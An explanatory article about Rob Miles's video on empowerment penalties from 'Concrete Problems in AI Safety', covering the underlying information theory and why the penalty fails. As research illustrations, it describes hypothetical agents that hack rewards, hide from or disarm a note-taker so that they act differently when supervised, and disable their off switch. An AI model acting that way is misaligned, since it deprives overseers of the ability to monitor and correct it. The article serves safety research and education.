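# Rob Miles's video "Empowerment: Concrete Problems in AI Safety part 2"

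## What is the video about, and how is it used in teaching?

"Empowerment: Concrete Problems in AI Safety part 2" is a short educational video by Rob Miles, a British science communicator, who published it in 2017 on his YouTube channel, Robert Miles AI Safety. It discusses a proposal to make AI systems less prone to accidents by taking points away from a system when it gains influence over its surroundings. Influence here means what the system could do to its surroundings from its current position, whether or not it does it. The proposal comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Amodei, Olah and four other researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They suggested measuring influence with empowerment, the quantity from information theory that gives the video its title. Empowerment is roughly the degree of control that a system's available actions give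 it over what happens next.

The video is part of a series in which Miles explains the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to a general audience. Part 1 covers negative side effects, part 1.5 covers positive ones, and later parts cover reward hacking, supervision and exploration. Part 2, on empowerment, is still about the first of the paper's five problems and is based on a passage of only four paragraphs.

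About a year after the paper appeared, Miles also gave an overview of the whole paper on Computerphile, the YouTube channel about computing where he first made videos. According to VoiceTube's transcript of that overview, he valued the paper for listing problems that researchers could make progress on immediately. He thought worries about a far-off superintelligence were important but hard to act on, because nobody knew much about what such a system would be like or how to build it. He recommended the paper as readable by almost anyone, but warned that it leaves out much of AI safety because it deals only with accidents.

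### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, builds a system to do it, and gets harmful results that nobody intended. They thought public discussion had become needlessly speculative because it dwelt on extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines. They preferred to discuss machine learning as engineers already practised it, and most of their examples involved a fictional office-cleaning robot.

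The robot is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to score well on a goal it has been given. The score is a number called the reward, which the agent is designed to maximize over time. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning the paper mostly discusses, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on what the designers include in the reward and what they leave out.

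The same robot can go wrong in five ways, one for each problem in the paper. It might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster, which is a negative side effect. It might switch off its own vision so that it finds no messes and still earns its full reward, which is reward hacking. It should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but it can't keep asking people what belongs to whom, so its designers need a way to supervise it with few questions. While it experiments with ways of mopping, it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits learned in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor. In the Computerphile overview, Miles compared this robot with an example he had used before, a machine that runs over a baby on its way to fetch a cup of tea.

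The empowerment proposal concerns side effects, which are changes to the surroundings that the task did not require and the reward does not count. Suppose a robot's job is to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

Simon Fraser University's *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a set of course notes on the paper, puts numbers on the case. The robot earns 100 points for picking up the box and another 100 for taking it to a storage room. It scores 200 whether or not the vase survives, so the score gives it no reason to avoid the vase if smashing it is even slightly more convenient. If a broken vase loses the robot 10 points, it scores 190 for smashing the vase and 200 for going round it, so it goes round as long as the detour loses it fewer than 10 points in some other way.

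That fix works for one vase. The notes also list a glass, a phone, a window and a baby, but nobody could complete the list, because nobody knows in advance everything that might be in the room. A designer who rewards one aspect of a large environment has in effect told the agent that the rest is worth nothing, and the agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The designer wanted something closer to "move the box, within the limits of common sense", but common sense is hard to write down.

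Amodei and colleagues had two reasons for looking for a general remedy for side effects instead of leaving designers to fix them task by task. First, side effects are similar across very different jobs. For example, a robot should avoid knocking over furniture whether it is cleaning or painting. Second, side effects tend to be harmful on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, and a random disturbance is more likely to make them worse than better. The second reason seems right for offices and living rooms, but it is weaker where the existing state of things is bad.

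### From impact to influence

The first remedy is an impact penalty (called an "impact regularizer" in the paper), which designers subtract from the reward when the agent changes its surroundings. The agent still moves the box, but now has a reason to disturb little else. An influence penalty would instead reduce the reward according to what the agent has put itself in a position to change.

An impact penalty is harder to write than it sounds. The obvious version measures how far the room has drifted from its starting state. A robot with that penalty would resist every change, including the ones people make. According to the Simon Fraser notes, it might even restrain anyone in the room, since people who can't move change less. A better version compares the outcome with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the robot had stood still. But a robot that suddenly stops while carrying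 a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps working. The measured impact can also depend on how the designers describe the world to the robot. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant object or as one that is always changing.

Even a penalty that got all of this right would leave a gap, which Amodei and colleagues illustrate with a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. The robot doesn't plan to use the water there, and may just be taking the shortest route to somewhere else. Nothing gets wet, and if we look only at what has changed, a bucket has moved from one room to another and there is no damage. They still thought we might prefer the robot not to bring the water into the room, even if it's convenient.

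"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't argue at length for keeping a robot with a bucket of water away from sensitive equipment, but the reasoning is easy to supply. In the corridor, a software fault or a clumsy turn would only wet the floor. Once the robot is in the room, the same fault could destroy the equipment. People make similar rules for each other. A ban on drinks in a server room applies to careful employees as well as careless ones, and nobody takes it as an accusation. A good impact penalty would already cover the bucket if the robot predicted the chance of a spill. But a designer who worries about accidents is worrying partly about the ones the robot fails to predict. A penalty on influence doesn't depend in the same way on the robot foreseeing its own mistakes, because it measures only what the robot's actions could bring about.

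To turn this into a penalty, designers need to measure influence as a number. Amodei and colleagues suggested empowerment as that measure but warned that it would not quite work as written.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketches five approaches to side effects, one of which is penalising influence. Designers might also write an impact penalty by hand, or have agents learn one over many tasks, so that what a painting robot learns about leaving furniture alone carries over to a cleaning robot. They might build agents that take account of the interests of everyone affected, on the grounds that a side effect everybody likes is no problem. Or they might leave the agent uncertain about its own reward, with a starting assumption that random changes are more likely to do harm than good. The paper presents all five as preliminary ideas rather than finished safety techniques.

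### Miles, his channel and the classroom

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and then began a PhD in AI, which he left in 2011. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an interview for the online show Doom Debates, Shapira presents his departure as a decision to concentrate on explaining AI safety to the public. Miles describes a more gradual change in the same interview. He enjoyed making videos for Computerphile, had some sign that he was good at it, and only slowly came to think that he could do it for a living. When he started his own channel, Computerphile's viewers followed him so readily that he remembers having a thousand subscribers before his videos had a thousand views in total. He told Shapira that he can't bring himself to say anything false in a video, but that the core concepts of AI safety are not complicated and can be simplified a great deal without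 doing so.

Miles discussed his methods at more length in a 2021 interview with Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, titled *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*. Miles thought that people overestimate how much a science video has to simplify, and that there is demand for detailed explanation. He blamed advertising for much of what is wrong with popular science on television, because it rewards whatever draws the most viewers. His own work was paid for by supporters on Patreon, a site where audiences pay creators directly, and by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, so he could treat YouTube as free hosting and ignore the way it favors frequent uploads. He wanted each video to be the best on its subject, and saw no point in making one if he would rather recommend somebody else's. He admitted that, as a result, he worked slowly, threw out half-made videos and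 published at irregular intervals.

Miles's case for using YouTube is that people misreport where they learned things. In conversation, someone will credit an idea to a book when they actually got it from a summary, a blog post or a video, because they name the most respectable source they think they can get away with. (Miles said that he does it too.) Books therefore look more influential than they are, and videos less, so a researcher who is willing to lose a little status can reach people through a medium that others neglect. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of a particular video harder to trace. If Miles is right, many of the people who learned about empowerment from him would cite the paper.

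By 2021 Miles had also noticed that viewers who finished his videos had nowhere obvious to go next. He set up a Discord server, at first for about a hundred of his paying supporters. A bot called Stampy collected questions from the YouTube comments and posted them there. Members argued over an answer and marked good drafts with a stamp, and once a draft had enough stamps, the bot posted it back under the video. The weight of each member's stamp depended on how many stamps their own answers had earned, and from whom. The weights therefore formed a system of linear equations, which Miles anchored by fixing his own weight at one. Later, the interview covers ways of limiting an AI's impact on the world.

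The channel's audience is large for such a technical subject. The Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*, recorded on 21 November 2023, puts the channel at 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video at about 600,000 views. In 2021 Greenberg had mentioned technical safety videos with close to a million views, which is hard to reconcile with the later figure unless he was counting the ones on Computerphile. In March 2026 the resource list *Media channels* (2026) described Miles's channel as the most popular for AI safety education.

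There is some evidence of what that audience went on to do. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch (2025) tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels, using the average Miles video as the standard for how well the others get their message across. Abramovitch asked around fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. The poll was informal, and the respondents were probably already close to the subject. Another YouTuber, unhappy with his own rating, objected under the post that Miles comes to mind first mainly because he started earliest and shows his face on screen. That may well explain why everyone named Miles first, but it does less to explain why three people said his videos led them to work in the field.

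These figures all describe the channel, so they don't show how many people learned about empowerment from part 2. No course or reading list appears to assign the video. The Simon Fraser notes are the closest in subject. They teach the same passage of the paper, including the bucket of water example, but don't mention Miles or link to him. In two lines, they define empowerment as the agent's control over its environment and add that lowering it intuitively makes a negative side effect less likely. They leave out the paper's warning about the idea, so a student who relied on them alone would come away with a more hopeful view of the penalty than the paper gives.

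## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Amodei and colleagues explain empowerment with an agent locked in a small room. The agent has low empowerment because it can't affect anything outside. If it has a key, its empowerment is higher, even if it never uses the key, because within a few steps it could be outside and changing things there.

Suppose the agent could end up in four places if it is locked in the room, and in sixteen if it has the key. It then has 2 bits of empowerment without the key and 4 bits with it. This calculation comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines.

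### Bits, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Identifying one of four equally likely possibilities takes two bits, and identifying one of eight takes three. In general, identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach N.

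When some possibilities are more likely than others, there is less uncertainty to remove. Entropy, written H, measures this uncertainty. It is calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the logarithm of one over that probability, then adding up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because a guess of heads is nearly always right.

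Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the agent's action and S′ the state of things afterwards. Then

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know which action the agent took. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they do know. If the actions don't affect the outcome, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

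Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always does the same thing scores zero, even if it could do many other things, because its choice of action explains none of the variation in what happens. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. A telephone line's capacity, for example, depends on the line and not on what callers say.

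### From capacity to empowerment

Empowerment treats the agent's surroundings as such a line. The action is the signal that goes in, and the later state is what comes out. For an agent in state s,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here p(a) gives the probability of each available action, and "max" means the highest mutual information that any set of these probabilities would produce. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure and distinguished it from the change an agent actually makes. The probabilities are hypothetical, so a robot could stand still all day and still have high empowerment.

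The calculation also has to treat actions as free choices. If a person takes an umbrella whenever rain is coming, their actions share information with the weather, but they have no control over it. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the early research, therefore defines the channel by intervention, which means setting the action independently of the circumstances and seeing what changes as a result.

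One action is rarely enough to show what an agent can do. The agent with the key has to walk to the door, unlock it and go through. In n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state after the last one, and n is called the horizon. If the horizon is one step and the door is several steps away, the key adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a room whose walls are just beyond its next step has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field.

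Most calculations fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the agent can't change its plan halfway through. Letting it respond to what it sees can increase its empowerment, but makes the calculation much harder. Salge and colleagues expected this increase to be small in most cases.

Researchers also differ over what S′ should be. Amodei and colleagues use the future state of the environment. Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's later sensor readings, so influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. *Empowerment*, a second paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, even indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) covers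 both versions with one formula, in which a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that matter and can select all of them.

The sensor version suits an animal or robot that has to estimate its empowerment from its own experience. The world-state version seems better for preventing accidents, because a robot can ruin equipment it can't detect.

### Three worked examples

The locked room is the simplest case because each action has one certain result. Knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero. The maximum then occurs when every reachable outcome is equally likely, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Four reachable positions give 2 bits, and sixteen give 4 bits. The number of actions doesn't matter in itself, so an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result has zero empowerment.

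Now take a switch that is supposed to turn a lamp on or off but does the opposite of what the agent chooses 10% of the time. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the same kind of channel to describe a faulty disk drive that flips one stored digit in ten. If the agent chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the lamp is equally likely to end up either way, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the choice still faces a 90–10 uncertainty about the lamp:

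0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

Subtracting this from 1 leaves about 0.53 bits. That is the capacity, because both settings are equally unreliable and favoring one of them would not raise the figure.

A switch that works 90% of the time gives only about half a bit because nobody can tell from the lamp when the switch has gone wrong. If it visibly broke down 10% of the time, it would give 0.9 bits. A switch that did the opposite half the time would give zero bits, since the lamp would be random whatever the agent chose. One that always did the opposite would give a full bit, because the agent could get the result it wanted by choosing the opposite setting.

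The third example shows why the definition takes a maximum. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks among them with equal probability, it reaches the second state once in a hundred tries on average, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). By that measure the agent has almost no influence. But it can reliably bring about either state, so the capacity is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The agent achieves this maximum by taking the last action half the time and splitting the other half among the remaining 99.

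The gap between the results for equal probabilities and the best probabilities can widen as the horizon grows. Jung and colleagues also work through a small world with two actions and three states, including a dead end the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, the agent has two distinct options at one step. At five steps it has 32 action sequences, but many of them end in the dead end. The effective number of options falls to 1.14 with equal probabilities but stays at 2 with the best ones, because the maximization gives no weight to sequences that merely duplicate each other.

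### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

With 100 actions and two certain outcomes, it is easy to see which probabilities are best. When results are noisy and overlap, it usually isn't. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts from a guess and repeatedly shifts probability towards actions whose results stand out. On the example of the 100 actions it goes as follows:

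1. Give every action the same probability, 0.01. The common outcome now has a probability of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01.
2. For each action, calculate a number d that measures how far its results differ from the results of the whole mixture. When an action has one certain outcome, d is the natural logarithm of one over that outcome's current probability. For each of the 99 ordinary actions, d is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. For the odd one, it is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6.
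3. Multiply each action's probability by e raised to the power d. An ordinary action goes from 0.01 to about 0.0101, and the odd action from 0.01 to 1.
4. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The ordinary actions now sum to 1 and the odd action is also 1, so the total is 2. The odd action ends up with a probability of 0.5, and the others share the remaining 0.5.
5. Recalculate d for each action and take the average, weighted by the new probabilities. Both outcomes now have a probability of 0.5, so every d is ln 2 and the estimate of empowerment is 0.69 nats.
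6. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate stops changing. Here another round multiplies every probability by 2 and then divides by 2, so the algorithm has finished.

One update is enough in this case because the results are certain. In a noisy case, d is an average over an action's possible results, and the estimate may approach the answer over many updates. The starting probabilities must all be above zero, because each update multiplies them and an action that starts at zero would stay at zero.

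The algorithm also needs the probability that each action will lead to each outcome. In some of Jung and colleagues' experiments, the agent estimated these probabilities by fitting a statistical model to the transitions it had observed. If that model is inaccurate, the agent's estimate of its own empowerment can be too.

### The cost of looking further ahead

The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly 10 million over ten. In Jung and colleagues' version of the algorithm, each round compares every sequence with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of sequences. Going from five steps to ten raises the number of comparisons from about 10 million to about 95 trillion. If all results are certain, it is enough to count the states the agent can reach.

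Empowerment is also harder to calculate for continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's arm. If an agent could set an angle and read it back with perfect precision, it could store unlimited information in the digits, and its empowerment could be infinite. Researchers therefore have to assume some noise, and the figure they get depends partly on how much they assume.

Even with noise, the sums in the algorithm become integrals that are hard to solve exactly. Jung and colleagues estimated them by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing random outcomes for each action sequence and averaging them. Sampling doesn't reduce the number of sequences, and they typically looked only three or five steps ahead. According to Salge and colleagues, all the applications in Jung and colleagues' paper had to be computed offline, which rules out the method for a robot that has to act before the computation finishes.

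Other approximations save more time. Salge and colleagues describe "impoverished" empowerment, which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most, extends them from where they end, and repeats. This can miss states the agent could have reached only from a discarded endpoint. They also describe a method that assumes small actions have proportionate effects and noise follows a bell curve. Fast formulas already exist for the capacity of such channels, but the answer is reliable only where the assumptions roughly hold. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) replaced the sampling with neural networks and formulas for bell curves. In a test on a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest when the pendulum was balanced upright and still.

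A horizon can be too long, even with unlimited computing power. Salge and colleagues give the example of a 100-cell maze with a horizon of 100 steps. The agent can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, wherever it stands, and can't be used to tell a good position from a bad one. For the agent in the locked room, a useful horizon has to be long enough to include opening the door, but how much longer it should be is a matter of judgment.

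### A measure built to be maximized

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire wanted a general-purpose goal for animals and artificial agents, not a way to restrain them. Designers otherwise had to invent and adjust a new goal for every task. Players of the board game Othello had discovered that having many moves available helps, even before they know which one they will want. Klyubin and colleagues saw the same pattern in chimpanzees that seek status and people who seek money. They summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

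They also had an evolutionary argument. An animal can't learn from a fatal mistake, but an inner preference for having options could steer it away from danger earlier. An animal that gets eaten has zero empowerment, because all its actions then have the same effect. Salge and colleagues still considered this hypothesis unproven in 2013.

One of the first experiments used a simulated agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it could move to one of four neighboring cells or stay put, and it could sense its position. In five steps it could reach 61 cells, so its empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere on the grid. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. A fixed box slightly lowered empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits, because it blocked some routes. When the agent could push the box and sense the box's position, empowerment nearby rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about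 221 distinguishable outcomes. There were more outcomes because the agent could end up in the same cell with the box in different places.

When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. But the agent could still move the box as well as before. A calculation based on the state of the world would have given the higher figures. Using the agent's sensor readings instead can therefore leave out a real ability.

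The experiment also shows the appeal of empowerment as a drive. An agent that sought empowerment would approach a box it could push and avoid one it couldn't, even though nobody had told it that boxes were interesting. In a simulated taxi, Jung and colleagues similarly found that empowerment rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, near the destination, although the calculation included no reward for delivering anyone. The drive is less useful when the goal lies somewhere with few options, because an agent that only maximizes empowerment won't go there.

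Researchers still build agents that maximize empowerment. Shah and colleagues simulated pairs of mechanically linked pendulums, each acting to increase its own empowerment. Pairs of similar strength cooperated, while in unequal pairs one came to dominate the other, although neither had dominance as a goal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that researchers usually maximize empowerment and that agents built to do so avoid walls and pick up keys. The paper instead proposes penalizing empowerment.

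## Why does penalising empowerment fail to limit harm?

Amodei and colleagues describe the penalty only in words, but it is easy to write down. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of an impact penalty. At every step the agent receives its reward minus a weight times some measure of its impact. With empowerment as the measure, this becomes

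penalized reward = R(s, a) − β × E(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and E(s′) is the agent's empowerment, in bits, in the state that follows. The designers choose the weight β. If β is 1, each bit of empowerment lowers the agent's total reward by one point per step.

For the robot in the locked room, the key adds 2 bits of empowerment, so the robot loses 2 extra points for each step it carries the key. If a job outside is worth 100 points and the robot needs the key for ten steps, the penalty is 20 points and the robot still does the job. It then has a reason to put the key back, because keeping it for another hundred steps would lose 200 points. A bucket of water also adds empowerment, because a robot carrying one could pour the water in many different places, so the penalty applies to both objects without a specific rule for either.

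Penalising empowerment fails to limit harm when an agent's empowerment, measured in bits, doesn't correspond to the amount of harm it could do. Amodei and colleagues give three cases where this happens.

### The power button

Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes. Its two options, pressing and not pressing, give it at most one bit of empowerment. If the penalty is one point per bit, the agent loses at most one point per step while it stands beside the button, the same as it would beside a switch that controls a single lamp. A robot in an empty warehouse with 1,024 places to stop has 10 bits of empowerment and loses 10 points per step, so it would lose fewer points by leaving the warehouse and waiting by the button.

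Over several steps, the limit rises to one bit per step, provided the final state shows when the agent pressed. But the limit still depends on the number of choices, not the number of homes.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that empowerment measures precision of control more than total impact. For example, the driver of a runaway truck with no brakes or steering has zero empowerment, because nothing the driver does changes where the truck ends up, but the truck may still kill someone. This is a problem for a proposal meant to prevent accidents, because many accidents happen when someone loses control of a machine.

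The penalty would also reward a robot for making things less reliable. A perfect lamp switch gives one bit of empowerment, but one that works 90% of the time gives only about half a bit, so the robot could cut this part of its penalty almost in half by slightly damaging a perfect switch.

### The note-taker

The penalty can also be far too large. Suppose someone in the room writes down everything the robot does. If the robot has 8 actions and the horizon is 10 steps, there are 8¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion. Each one leads to different notes, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 8¹⁰ = 30 bits. This is the maximum possible for 8 actions and 10 steps, even though the robot's only impact may be on what the notes say.

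If the same robot would have 4 bits with nobody writing, the note-taker adds 26 points to its penalty at each step. This gives the robot a reason to hide from the note-taker or take away the pen. A camera or an automatic log would have the same effect. Amodei and colleagues don't discuss this consequence, but it seems worse than the mismeasurement, since people who worry about a robot will probably want to keep records of what it does. An empowerment penalty would therefore give a robot a new reason to behave differently when it is supervised. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents, makes it a safety requirement that an agent behave the same way whether or not a supervisor is present.

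Measuring empowerment by the robot's own sensors would help here, as long as the robot can't read the notes. But if the robot can't see the million homes, the button that controls their electricity would count as zero bits of empowerment.

### Breaking the vase

An intact vase is something the robot could break. By breaking it now, the robot loses that option and reduces its empowerment.

Suppose the robot can reach 16 positions within its horizon, and can also break the vase or leave it alone wherever it ends up. That makes 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. Once the vase is in pieces, and assuming that the robot can't do anything distinguishable with the pieces, only 16 outcomes remain, or 4 bits. Breaking the vase saves one bit at every later step. The robot gains from breaking it whenever

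β × (bits saved) × (steps remaining) > cost of breaking the vase

If the empowerment penalty has a weight of 1 and the robot loses 10 points for breaking a vase, it scores higher by breaking the vase when more than ten steps remain. Designers could reduce the weight to 0.001, but a robot that takes one step per second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour day, so breaking the vase at the start of the day would still save it 28.8 points. The saving shrinks if later rewards count for less than immediate ones, but it doesn't disappear.

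Usually nobody has thought of the vase, so the agent isn't penalised for breaking it and loses only the time it takes to reach it. The empowerment penalty might make an agent cross the room to break a vase, when otherwise it might only have broken one that was in its way.

The same reasoning makes the power button worse. If the button works only once, pressing it removes the option of pressing it later. Causing the blackout therefore lowers the agent's penalty by one bit per step, just as throwing away a key would. The designers wanted the agent to throw away the key, but the formula doesn't distinguish that from the other two.

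One of Leike and colleagues' test worlds contains a similar problem. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can move it back. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. A separate score, which the agent can't see, deducts another 10 points if the box ends up in a corner. If empowerment is measured over enough steps to include moving the box, penalising it should make the short route more attractive, because a stuck box leaves the agent with fewer possible outcomes.

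### Why a better weight doesn't help

All these failures occur because empowerment, measured in bits, depends on how many outcomes an agent can tell apart and choose between, not on how much those outcomes matter. Even in the bucket of water example, the penalty only partly works. It gives the robot a reason to put the bucket down, but no particular reason to keep it away from electronics. The penalty is the same in a corridor as in a room full of electronics if both have the same number of distinguishable places to spill water.

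Adjusting the weight can't correct this, because the weight multiplies every bit by the same amount. To set a penalty of 100 points per step for standing beside the power button, designers would need a weight of 100. The penalty for working in front of the note-taker would then be 3,000 points per step.

The weight is hard to choose even for better measures. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists this choice as one of three practical difficulties with impact penalties, along with choosing the baseline and the measure of how far the agent has departed from it. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever performed best on a hidden score that represented what the designers really wanted. This is reasonable in a toy world, but designers who could write down such a score for a real office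 wouldn't need the penalty.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, suggests a more cautious method for a different penalty. Designers start with a heavy weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. With an empowerment penalty, this would allow dangerous actions early. Suppose the robot could earn an extra 10 points per step either by standing at the power button, which adds 1 bit of empowerment, or by working in front of the note-taker, which adds 26. The robot would be willing to stand at the button once the weight fell below 10, but it wouldn't work in front of the note-taker until the weight fell below about 0.38.

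### The task and the horizon

An empowerment penalty can also interfere with the task. A robot that is supposed to move a box must be able to move it, and that ability counts as empowerment. In Klyubin and colleagues' grid world, being near a pushable box added as much as 1.86 bits of empowerment. With a weight of 10, the penalty for that would be up to 18.6 points per step. Eleven steps beside the box could cancel the 200 points that the robot in the Simon Fraser notes gets for its job.

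An impact penalty has a milder version of this problem, because moving the box is itself a change, but an agent can complete a task while changing very little else. An influence penalty discourages the agent from getting into a position to complete the task, which it has to do first. The same problem arises for the project plan *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, which proposes estimating how much empowerment language-model agents have, and later using human feedback to train "disempowered, helpful" ones. To be helpful, such an agent would need to keep its influence over whatever it was helping with, so the training would have to reduce its influence selectively.

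Turner's main objection is that the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and a small change in it can abruptly change the measured empowerment. If the power button is five steps away and takes one more step to press, it adds nothing to empowerment at a horizon of five steps but a full bit at six.

Empowerment also may not converge as the horizon grows. Turner gives a small world in which it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. A hall with four side rooms has this property if the agent must move at every step and each room opens only onto the hall. An agent starting in the hall can reach any of the four rooms in one step, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After two steps it is always back in the hall, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the horizon grows, so designers can't avoid choosing a horizon by using a long-run value.

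The length of the horizon matters even for the key. At a short horizon, the robot's empowerment rises when it picks up the key. At a longer one, its empowerment is high while the key is still on the table, because it could already pick up the key and leave the room. The robot then has little reason to leave the key there. In Salge and colleagues' maze, where a long horizon makes empowerment equal everywhere, the penalty would subtract the same number at every step and wouldn't affect where the agent went.

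Turner suggests that a better measure might use the agent's whole path through the world, not just the final state. That would fix the problem with the hall, because the four rooms would still count after the agent had left them, but it wouldn't make a million homes count for more than one lamp.

### Proposed repairs

Amodei and colleagues left the search for better versions of the penalty to future research. The simplest repair is to penalise empowerment over only most aspects of the outcome. Designers could leave out the position of the box, so that the robot isn't penalised for being able to do its job. They could also leave out the notebook, which would solve the note-taker problem. But the power supply would still count for only one bit. If the penalty covers the vase, the robot has a reason to break it, and if it doesn't, the vase is unprotected. Designers would also have to decide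 in advance which parts of the world the penalty should cover, and a general penalty was supposed to spare them that work.

Leike and colleagues suggest minimizing only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. Their example is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the difference in information, or in "value", between the current and future states. They say the idea needs more research before anyone can define it exactly, so a test of it depends partly on how the tester interprets it.

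The note-taker probably stops being a problem. Writing notes destroys very little, and if every sequence of actions fills the same amount of paper, the difference is the same whatever the robot does. The power button is harder because the agent's choice has only two outcomes. Even if designers could put a value on electricity for a million homes, a quantity with two possible values carries at most one bit, however far apart those values are. If engineers can restore the power, a measure of irreversible effects might leave out the blackout altogether. The vase also remains a problem, because a robot has the power to destroy an intact vase but not a broken one.

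Krakovna and colleagues consider penalising only a fall in empowerment below a baseline, such as the level the robot would have if it did nothing. This removes the reason to break the vase, since breaking it lowers empowerment and now loses the robot points. But the penalty no longer discourages the robot from taking the key or going to the power button, because both raise its empowerment. Pressing a button that works only once would lower its empowerment by a single bit.

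They also found that a penalty for losing empowerment can fail to protect a vase. In one of their simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Suppose a robot takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase breaks when it reaches the end. The robot has lost the outcomes that involve an intact vase and gained others that involve the sushi. If it has gained as many outcomes as it lost, its empowerment hasn't fallen, so it isn't penalised for breaking the vase.

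A penalty on losses alone can also make an agent harder to switch off. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with two related measures, which track the states an agent can still reach and the goals it can still achieve. When the baseline was doing nothing, agents penalised only for decreases disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for changes in either direction did not. Turner explains that if doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown ends up more capable than the baseline, and a penalty on losses ignores that gain. Neither experiment used empowerment, but the same explanation applies, because an agent that is off has no empowerment.

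*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, a research proposal, goes further in this direction and would penalize robots for moves that lead to low empowerment. It treats low empowerment as a sign of risk and predicts fewer safety violations, though it reports only expected results. The penalty makes sense for a robot that is about to get stuck or fall over, but it would give the robot in the locked room a reason to take the key.

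Penalizing both increases and decreases in empowerment would discourage the robot from taking the key and from breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues warn that two-way penalties on their own measures can make it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want. With empowerment as the measure, the robot could still swap the sushi for the vase without a penalty, and going to the power button would still incur a one-bit penalty.

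## What have researchers tried instead?

An empowerment penalty is based on the idea that an agent's options are dangerous, but most of the research that followed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" tries to preserve options. Researchers who still wanted to limit the agent penalized it for destroying options or for changing what it could achieve. Others stopped trying to limit the agent directly and instead had it protect the options of the people around it.

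### Choosing a baseline

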